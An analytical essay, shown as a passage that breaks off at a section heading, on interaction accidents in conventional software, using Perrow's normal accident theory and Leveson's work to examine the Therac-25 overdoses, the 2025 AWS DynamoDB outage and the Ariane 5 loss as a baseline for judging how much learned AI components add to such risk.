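# Interaction accidents in conventional software, and how much learned components add to them

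## What an interaction accident is, and what the comparison needs

An interaction accident is a serious loss, such as deaths, a destroyed vehicle, a long outage or a large sum of money, that is caused by how the parts of a system work together and can't be explained by examining any one part alone. Conventional software has a long record of such accidents, including the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 treatment machine, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, and two pricing programs that raised the price of a biology book to $23.7 million. Engineers now build trained models into the same kinds of systems. If conventional software already interacts in ways nobody foresaw, how much of the risk in AI deployments is new?

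Several writers expect AI to increase interaction accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Viewpoint*, apply to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in certain systems if they run long enough. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues more specifically that a broader role for AI components makes a system harder to comprehend, and so increases accidents of Perrow's kind. These arguments suggest an increase but not how large it would be. Estimating its size requires a baseline rate, which is the number of interaction failures per unit of exposure in systems built only of conventional software. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as treatments, flights, miles or service-years. Programmers write the behaviour of conventional software as explicit instructions, normally against a stated specification, while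 a learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. The marginal increase is the change in the failure rate when one part is learned instead of conventional, with the task and the rest of the system held the same.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four things went wrong. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, that three of them had happened before and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Operators would have handled any one of them easily on its own. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half the core melted.

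Perrow traced this to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. It rises when one component serves several subsystems, when there are feedback loops and interacting controls, and when operators know the state of the machine only through indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line. A system is tightly coupled when a problem in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. In such a system, processing cannot be delayed, the steps have one fixed order, and the only buffers are those the designers included.

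The two properties vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when a component fails, everyone understands what happened but nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow claims that they will have accidents however careful people are. Small failures keep occurring because nothing people build is perfect. Sometimes two or more of them combine in a way that designers didn't anticipate and operators weren't trained for. The combination defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the failure through the system before they can work out what is happening.

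Adding precautions does not avoid the problem, because precautions are extra parts that can also interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, with a later afterword), Perrow gives the example of the Chernobyl meltdown, which tests of a new safety system helped cause. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

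Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though he says they are rare and accidents from component failure are vastly more common. He also excludes most of the famous disasters from the category. He judges that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill came from large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues go further in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) and count even Three Mile Island among the catastrophes whose hazards people knew about beforehand but did not act on. Perrow says the plant's designers had not conceived of the steam pockets that misled the operators. Both accounts can be partly right, since three of the individual failures had precedents but the combination apparently did not.

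### Accidents in which no part fails

The accidents Perrow describes start with failures, though these can be small. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, dropped the condition that something must fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she separates component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, in which every part may have met its requirements.

Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs generated spurious signals when they deployed during the descent, which was expected behaviour. The onboard software was required to shut down the descent engines on a signal from the legs, because its engineers had been told that such a signal would mean touchdown. It shut them down during the descent, and the lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked as intended.

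The example depends on a strict definition of failure. Leveson defines a component failure as not performing the intended function, as specified in the component's requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed. Reliability is then the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

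The same analysis applies to people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 passengers and crew died. A sister ship had made the crossing safely with its doors open a few years earlier, so the open doors alone do not explain the capsize. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made sensible decisions given the information they had, without knowing how their decisions affected the others.

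Dulac and colleagues hold that most software-related accidents stem from errors in the requirements, so the program did exactly what its programmers intended. Duplication, the usual engineering remedy, doesn't help with such errors, because a backup copy of the lander's program would also have cut the engines. Even with hardware, duplication protects only against independent faults. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off three newly installed oil plugs. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a flaw.

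### One test for sorting events

We can classify both Perrow's cases and Leveson's by asking whether each part behaved as its specification said. An unwanted event is an interaction failure if every part did, but their combination still produced the event. It is a component failure if one part's breach of its specification is enough to explain the event. At Three Mile Island, parts broke down, but no single breakdown is enough to explain the melted core, so it is also an interaction failure. An interaction accident is an interaction failure that causes serious loss.

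One problem with the test is that its result depends on what counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on Perrow's definitions, notes that an interface, where one part passes data, commands or timing to another, can itself count as a part. If the interface between the lander's legs and its software had its own specification, the crash would count as a component failure. The sensible remedy is to take the parts as their builders divided them, with the specifications that existed at the time of the accident.

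Wrong specifications also need a rule. If a requirement misdescribes another part of the system, as the lander's did, the event counts as an interaction accident. But a tax program that applies an outdated rate from its own specification belongs in neither class, because it met its requirements and didn't interact badly with another part.

The test is hardest to apply to learned components. Leveson points out that a component cannot fail if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements for it, because any behaviour is then acceptable. A trained model often has no written statement of what it should do in each case, only a target score on some set of examples. Applied literally, the test would class nearly every accident involving a model as an interaction accident, making learned components look worse than programmed ones by definition alone. A fair comparison requires judging the model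 by the requirements that a programmed component in its place would have to meet.

### Deterministic and specified, roughly

Conventional software is only roughly deterministic and specified. This weakens the objection that the comparison is lopsided because conventional software has both properties and a trained model has neither.

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state with the same input. Most programs come close to this when they run alone. When two programs run at the same time, the output can also depend on the order in which their steps alternate, which varies with the scheduler, the load on the machine and the speed of the network. Suppose two programs each add 1 to a stored count of 10 by reading the number, adding 1 and writing the result back. Their six steps can alternate in 20 different orders. In the 2 orders where one program finishes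 before the other begins, the count ends at 12. In the other 18, both programs read 10 and write 11, so one addition is lost. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 orders. These are not equally likely, so a tester may see only the right answer for months. *Complexity and Coupling* (2025) defines a set of tasks as complex when the timings that the scheduler actually produces cannot consistently stay inside the range that the design requires.

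Specifications have gaps for a different reason. Kroll and colleagues observe that a component is correct only under assumed conditions, so its specification is only as good as its writers' guess about where the component will run. The specification also covers little of the code that executes. Even a trivial application now depends on millions of lines of library and programming-language code (Hathaway, Eglash and Krishnamoorthy, *Interactive Complexity*, 2017), and its own programmers wrote almost none of that code.

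### Why the comparison has to count events

Interactive complexity has no agreed measure, so one cannot calculate it for a system with and without a learned component and compare the results. This lack of a measure is the main criticism of Perrow's theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argues that the theory applies only to a very small category of accidents, that its ill-defined concepts leave it unclear which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects.

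The best reply came from studies of oil refineries. Frederick Wolf treated a refinery as a network of process units, pipes and junctions, and used the largest number of states it could be in as an index of complexity. Refineries that were both complex by this index and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Perrow has cited this work as support, but the index applies only to refineries. In a later study of 70 American refineries over 1993–97, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) found a statistically significant link (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may come from budgets as well as from the process itself.

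Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to do the same for computers. He took three of Perrow's attributes and derived 15 measures from a graph of a system's requirements (one counts the independent paths through it). He then had 32 volunteers operate a more complex and a simpler version of a simulated lighting controller. In the first scenario, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simple one, and five of the 15 measures correlated with the volunteers' ratings. However, the study covered only one system and tested the measures against opinions rather than accidents. Hathaway and colleagues propose another metric, adapted from measures of object-oriented code. These quantities have no common unit, and none would give a figure for, say, a payment system before and after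 its owner adds a learned fraud detector.

Perrow's own forecasting suffered because nobody had a way to measure coupling in advance. In the later edition of his book, he treated the Y2K computer problem as the quintessential normal accident of the time. Many systems failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow gives much of the credit to the repair work beforehand, and also concedes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

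*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* also objects that no accident-free record can refute the theory, since an accident may still happen, and that an analyst can often change whether a normal accident occurred by redrawing the system's boundary. Dulac and colleagues accept the two dimensions but find Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and designers can also simplify and decouple systems. They argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and kept ample distance between aircraft.

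The remaining option is to count accidents. Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. They contrast this with a rival school's practice of asking how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, a standard so loose that an organisation with daily deaths might meet it. Counting is useful even when no failures have occurred. If a system has run for 1,000 service-years without an interaction failure, and the underlying rate is constant, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 service-years.

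### Share, rate and severity

Counting failures gives three quantities that are easy to confuse. The share is the number of interaction failures divided by the number of all failures. The rate is the number of interaction failures divided by exposure. Severity is the loss each interaction failure causes.

In an invented example, a programmed system has 100 failures in 1,000 service-years, 80 from components and 20 from interactions. Its owner replaces one module with a learned one that halves the component failures and doesn't affect the interaction failures. The share of failures that come from interactions rises from 20% to 33%, and someone reading only the incident reports might conclude that the learned module had made interactions more dangerous, although their rate is still 2 per 100 service-years. Shares are much easier to find than rates, because a share can be computed from incident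 reports alone, while a rate also requires a record of total operating time.

Events that begin in the same way can vary enormously in severity. The gas release at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none met the other conditions a disaster needs, such as the wrong wind and an unwarned population nearby. The standard formal definition of risk therefore separates likelihood from consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, give it as a set of triplets ⟨s, f, c⟩, where s is an accident scenario, f its likelihood and c its consequences. They add that analysts who use this definition tend to emphasise component failures over interactions. Analysts have to list a scenario before they can give it a likelihood, so they leave out interactions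 that nobody foresaw.

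## Timing and shared data: Therac-25 and the 2025 Amazon cloud outage

Interactions that depend on timing are especially hard to foresee, because two parts can work together correctly thousands of times before they act in the wrong order. A race condition exists when a result depends on which of two activities reaches shared data first. The two programs that each add 1 to a stored count have a race condition, which is why they sometimes lose an addition.

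In many race conditions, a program checks that something is true and then acts on the answer, but another program changes the data in between. Suppose a booking site checks that one seat is left and then sells it. If a second order passes the same check before the first sale goes through, the site sells the seat twice. Programmers prevent this by combining the check and the action into one indivisible (or "atomic") step. A flaw of this kind killed two patients in Texas in 1986. Another made one of Amazon's main databases unreachable in October 2025 and started a disruption that lasted more than 14 hours.

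### The fast edit at Tyler

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government records. To make X-rays, the machine fired a strong electron beam at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. To treat with electrons, it used a beam about 100 times weaker, which magnets spread over a safe area. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine could fire the X-ray-strength beam when the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

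The software was largely responsible for preventing this. It consisted of several tasks that took turns on one small computer and passed information to each other through shared variables. Those variables were also the only means of synchronising the tasks, and another task could run after a variable was tested but before it was set.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of electrons (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Most of her treatments used X-rays, and out of habit she typed "x" instead of "e". This is what happened inside the program:

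1. The keyboard task wrote the code for X-rays into a shared two-byte variable that held the mode and energy. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the task also set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine read the high byte of the variable, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
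3. The operator noticed her mistake. She pressed the "cursor up" key, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the 8 seconds were over. The keyboard task updated the variable, and the screen showed the new mode.
4. Another task read the low byte of the same variable and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The programmer had meant the magnet routine to catch edits like hers. For each magnet it called a delay routine, which looked for edits only while a second flag was on. But the delay routine switched that flag off at the end of its first run, so it missed every later edit.
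6. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine found the completion flag on. The program moved to the next phase and did not read the mode again.

The machine now had beam settings for X-rays and a turntable in position for electrons, and apparently nothing in the program compared the two. The screen showed "beam ready", so the operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manual did not explain. The display showed only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, because the beam had saturated the detectors. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient a second time. She could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over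 an area about a centimetre across. The patient died five months after the accident.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked with her until he could produce the message at will, which took practice because he had to type quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

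AECL's repair let the magnet routine switch off the second flag itself once every magnet was ready. AECL also fixed a related flaw that let the program leave data entry while the operator was still editing further up the screen, because the completion flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the command line.

### The counter at Yakima

Another flaw caused an overdose at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state on 17 January 1987. While the machine waited for a treatment to begin, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a one-byte counter. If the counter was not zero, a second task had to check the turntable's position before the beam could come on. One byte cannot hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass brought the counter back to zero, and the second task skipped the check.

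The operator had moved the turntable to a third position, in which a lamp and a mirror show where the beam will fall. The machine should not produce a beam in this position. He gave the command to bring the turntable back at the moment the counter was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with no target in its path and no magnets to spread it. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator gave the command to proceed. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed non-zero value in the counter instead of adding 1 to it.

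### Six overdoses and a safety claim

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six overdoses are known. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads. The doses below, which Leveson and Turner collected, are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Software cause |
|---|---|---|---|
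| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but well below the 1987 dose | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Missed edit |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Missed edit |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter |

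Fleischman, who has written about the case, counts three deaths from the overdoses. The Hamilton patient also died, but of cancer.

The Tyler clinic had used its machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if the risk had been constant, 500 patients without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 170. The risk probably wasn't constant, because the operator had learned to type faster and only fast edits triggered the fault. Leveson (1995) writes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this reliability as proof of safety.

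AECL's safety calculations were also unreliable. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. They redesigned the switch arrangement, and AECL told hospitals that this had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

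Leveson suggests that the figure may have come from combining the failure probability of such a switch, typically 1 in 100,000, with those of the other safeguards. Such calculations usually assume that the safeguards fail independently, and this one did not cover the software. The claim also did harm when a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985. The hospital's staff ruled out a malfunction partly because of AECL's figure and looked for other causes, including her heating pad.

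### The same bug on the Therac-20

The Therac-25 reused some routines from the Therac-20, an earlier machine that AECL had developed with a French partner. The Therac-20 had the same editing bug. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the bug on the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then ran without trouble for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the blown fuses to the bug.

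The Therac-20 had protective circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer and kept it off when the settings were wrong, so nobody was hurt. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, since the computer could do the monitoring.

The same bug therefore caused frequent but almost harmless interaction failures on the Therac-20 and rare but lethal ones on the Therac-25. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because its safety depends on the machine it controls. A record of accidents alone can thus badly understate how often parts interact wrongly. AECL's eventual changes to the Therac-25 included a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse and a sensor that monitors the turntable separately.

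### How an Amazon database lost its address

DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to customers and uses inside many of its own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates its name into the numerical addresses of load balancers that distribute requests among servers. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS updates them automatically.

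AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that this automation has two components. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists load balancers and how much traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate locations so the others can continue if one fails.

On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor picked up a plan and checked once, at the start, that it was newer than the plan in force. It then fell far behind while updating the addresses through which customers reach DynamoDB. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's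 main regional address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now active. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the name of the database in Northern Virginia stopped leading to any address.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified version of the system with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker, a program that tries every possible order of steps, found the fault with only four plans. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, the slower one then installs plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. A follow-up, *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), shows that the fault cannot occur if each Enactor does all its work in one indivisible step. It appears once the work is split into receiving a plan, applying it and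 cleaning up, which lets the Enactors work in parallel.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The delay came from the lock that an Enactor had to obtain for each address before changing it. If another Enactor held the lock, it waited and tried again. That night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. The engineers had known that an old plan could overwrite a newer one, and they had accepted this because the next update would correct the mistake. They had not considered that the old plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete it.

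The next update also failed, because of a feature for quick recovery. Each time an Enactor installed a plan, it recorded the previously active plan so that operators could return to it. The two changes formed one transaction, so neither could succeed without the other. With the active plan gone, the Enactor had nothing to record, and the transaction failed every time. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on a working Enactor.

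Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable, and each was sensible by itself. The outage illustrates Perrow's point that precautions are extra parts that can interact.

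### After the database came back

AWS's engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records within 50 minutes. They restored the records at 2:25 am, and all customers could connect again by 2:40, once their computers had discarded the empty answers they had stored. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, so about four-fifths of it came after the original fault was gone.

Much of the later trouble began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that host them. It holds a lease on each machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, leases slowly expired across the region, and EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to set up all the missing leases at once, so many that attempts timed out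 before they finished. Each failed attempt went back into the queue as new work. The manager was fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. Engineers had no recovery procedure for it. At 4:14 am, they limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 every lease was restored.

The recovery then created a backlog in the system that gives new virtual servers their network settings. Some of these servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they intermittently failed the health checks of another service, the Network Load Balancer. Its automation then removed healthy capacity. Engineers had to switch off part of this automation at 9:36 am.

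Some effects crossed boundaries that AWS had built to contain failures. Customers of its Redshift data service in every region temporarily lost one way of logging in to run queries, because Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. The console for contacting AWS support moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass an account database if the database failed to respond, but the database responded with invalid data, and the console locked out legitimate users.

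### A check that went out of date

In both cases, a program read shared data once and kept acting on that reading after the data changed. At Tyler, the Therac-25 software loaded beam settings for a mode that the operator then corrected. At Amazon, an Enactor confirmed that its plan was the newest, but installed it after many newer ones had appeared. A second check just before the action would have caught either mistake, provided the data could not change between the check and the action.

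The gap between check and action was about 8 seconds on the Therac-25 and usually very short at Amazon. The danger arose when the Tyler operator became faster and one Enactor became unusually slow, changes of pace that neither design measured or limited. Howard also said that most of the Planner's new plans dealt with routine changes that could have waited, and that the fault would have stayed hidden if the Planner had produced fewer plans.

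Ordinary testing rarely finds such faults. After the Therac-25 accidents, Ed Miller, who directed standards enforcement at the FDA's centre for medical devices, pointed out that these machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without harm. Howard said of the Amazon outage that a test of the faulty code might run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the failure.

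### Sorting the two cases

These were interaction failures if each part, as the builders had divided the system, did what its specification said. AECL had divided the program into tasks and routines, but an FDA reviewer complained in 1986 that the software apparently lacked documented specifications, so we have to judge the routines by their evident purpose. The delay routine would have worked if the magnet routine had called it only once, and the magnet routine would have worked if the delay routine had left the flag alone. Reading either routine by itself doesn't reveal the fault, so the Tyler overdoses count as interaction accidents. If the whole program counted as one part, they would be component failures, because the program failed to do its job when it prepared a beam the operator had cancelled.

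The 1987 overdose at Yakima is a component failure on either view. The set-up routine requested a check of the turntable by setting a counter to any number except zero, so it should never have set the counter to zero by accident. Anyone who knew what the counter meant could have found the mistake by reading that routine alone.

Whether the Amazon outage was purely an interaction accident depends on what counts as the Enactor's specification. The Planner and Route 53 worked normally, one Enactor installed a plan that had passed its check, and the other deleted a plan that was far out of date. But Howard said in his talk that his team built a formal model of the system after the outage, a mathematical description that a computer can check in full, and found that the original design did not contain the race. Later changes to the code had departed from the design in small ways, which the engineers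 located with the help of Amazon Q, an AI assistant that compared the model with the code then in use. If the design counts as the specification, the Enactor breached it, and the loss of the DNS record looks like a component failure.

That breach explains why a database was unreachable for under three hours, but not why EC2 still had trouble starting servers the next morning, when the database was healthy and the lease manager was working through its queue as programmed. The outage as a whole is therefore an interaction accident that probably began with a component failure, much as Three Mile Island began with several. Someone who classified it only by what AWS calls its root cause would label it a component failure accident.

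### Bad engineering or unavoidable interaction?

Many readers of the Therac-25 story conclude that the accidents came from careless work and that little can be learned from them about complex systems in general. Fleischman reads Leveson and Turner's findings as describing a poorly and carelessly designed machine, and plenty of evidence supports this. One person wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant hours of use. In September 1985, six months before the first Tyler accident, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November, but AECL did not install it then.

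The objection is right that the deaths were avoidable, since the Therac-20 had the same bug and its hardware made it harmless. Perrow does not count disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes as normal accidents, so the Therac-25 probably does not qualify. But an avoidable accident can still result from an interaction. Better practice would have made this one less likely or less severe, but the fault would still have been in how the routines interacted.

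Better practice did not prevent the Amazon outage. The DynamoDB team had made formal models of many other parts of its service, ran redundant copies and had rehearsed for failures, but the service still had a check that went out of date. A formal model at the design stage would not have found the flaw, because the flaw did not exist yet. But the team had fixed and validated the code by 22 October, two days after the outage, and a small model is enough to reproduce the race. The fault was hard to anticipate but easy to remove once someone knew where to look. That conclusion is weaker than Perrow's claim that such accidents will happen however careful people are, and two cases are too few to show how much less often they happen when people are careful.

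The baseline should also include poor engineering, because it should describe conventional software as companies build it, and the same companies will build systems with learned components. Frank Houston of the FDA observed at the time that much life-critical software came from small firms with little knowledge of safety engineering. Thirty years later, Leveson found that software often still replaces hardware safeguards and that specifications are often an afterthought. Comparing the Therac-25 with a carefully engineered AI system would understate how much learned components add, while comparing Amazon's automation with a hastily built AI system would overstate it.

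The Therac-25 is unusual in another respect. Its known faults were coding errors, not the flawed requirements that Leveson blames for most software-related accidents.

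## Old code in new conditions: Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

A requirement that was right when engineers wrote it can become wrong when someone moves the program to another system or changes the system around it, because an assumption behind it no longer holds. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way in 1996. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost $460 million when an update restarted trading code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

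### Thirty-seven seconds

Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four satellites meant to study the Earth's magnetic environment. Engineers had to rebuild all four, and the replacements flew four years later on two Soyuz rockets, according to ESA's *Portraits of Ariane 5*. Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) puts the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay.

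The rocket relied on an inertial reference system, a unit that calculates orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The unit sent its results to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Both were nearly the same as the unit on the older Ariane 4.

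The board of inquiry reconstructed the failure from flight data and the two units, which were recovered near the launch pad. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), gives the following sequence. Times are measured from main engine ignition, about seven seconds before lift-off.

1. Before launch, an alignment routine in each unit found north and the direction of gravity. It needed the rocket to stand still, so its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.
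2. The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value climbed much higher than anyone expected.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the backup unit tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The number did not fit, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction.
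4. The specification required the same response to any exception. The unit had to report a failure, store the circumstances in memory and shut its processor down. The backup did so.
5. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
6. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated them as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
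7. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At 39 seconds it began to break up under the force of the air, and the boosters' separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

A signed 16-bit integer can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Suppose the horizontal bias reached 10,000 (an invented figure) at some point in an Ariane 4 flight. If the bias grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would be 50,000 at the same point in an Ariane 5 flight, where the velocity is five times as high. That exceeds the maximum by 17,233. A processor that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have stored −15,536 and continued running, perhaps harmlessly, since the alignment results no longer served a purpose.

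### Why nobody protected the conversion

The routine kept running after lift-off because Ariane 4's engineers had planned for late stops in the countdown. If the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the routine run for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode, long enough for ground equipment to regain control after a stop. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

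The programmers knew that such conversions could fail. An analysis had found seven variables at risk, but protecting them all would have used processor time, and the project wanted to keep the load on the unit's computer to at most 80%. The programmers protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose early trajectory kept it well below the limit. Even so, the board found that nobody had fully worked out what values it could take after lift-off. The source code did not record the reasons for the choice, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find them among the many project documents.

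The partners in the project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against that specification, so it never tested the unit on an Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a test was possible on the ground, using simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation.

The simulations of complete flights could also have exposed the fault, but they used software models in place of the two units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. Its engineers considered the units already qualified, and their test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software. They also needed a model to simulate a unit breaking down. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that proving the whole system worked together mattered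 more than precision. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, the failure happened again. One realistic test would therefore have exposed this fault, unlike the race conditions in the Therac-25 and at Amazon, which could go undetected through many tests.

### Two identical units

The board saw a bias throughout Ariane 5's development towards guarding against random failures, such as a worn-out circuit. A backup is a good defence against these. If each unit fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. It then makes sense to shut a unit down at the first sign of trouble, because the other is almost certainly working.

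Both units ran the same program on the same flight, so a trajectory that caused an overflow in one was bound to cause it in the other. This was a common-mode failure, like the L-1011's loss of oil pressure, and the required response switched off two units whose hardware was healthy. Lions attributes that response to the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, and said that a sensor should keep sending its best estimate.

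Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, finds that the designers assumed, apparently without ever stating it, that at most one unit would fail and that a failed unit would go silent. Both units failed, and the active one sent diagnostic data instead of going silent. Correcting only the second assumption would not have saved the flight, because the rocket would still have had no guidance. A third or fourth identical unit would not have helped either. Le Lann argues that engineers should use identical backups only if they can prove the shared design correct, and should otherwise build the backups differently. The argument applies to any shared design, including several AI systems built on the same trained model.

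### A specification for another rocket

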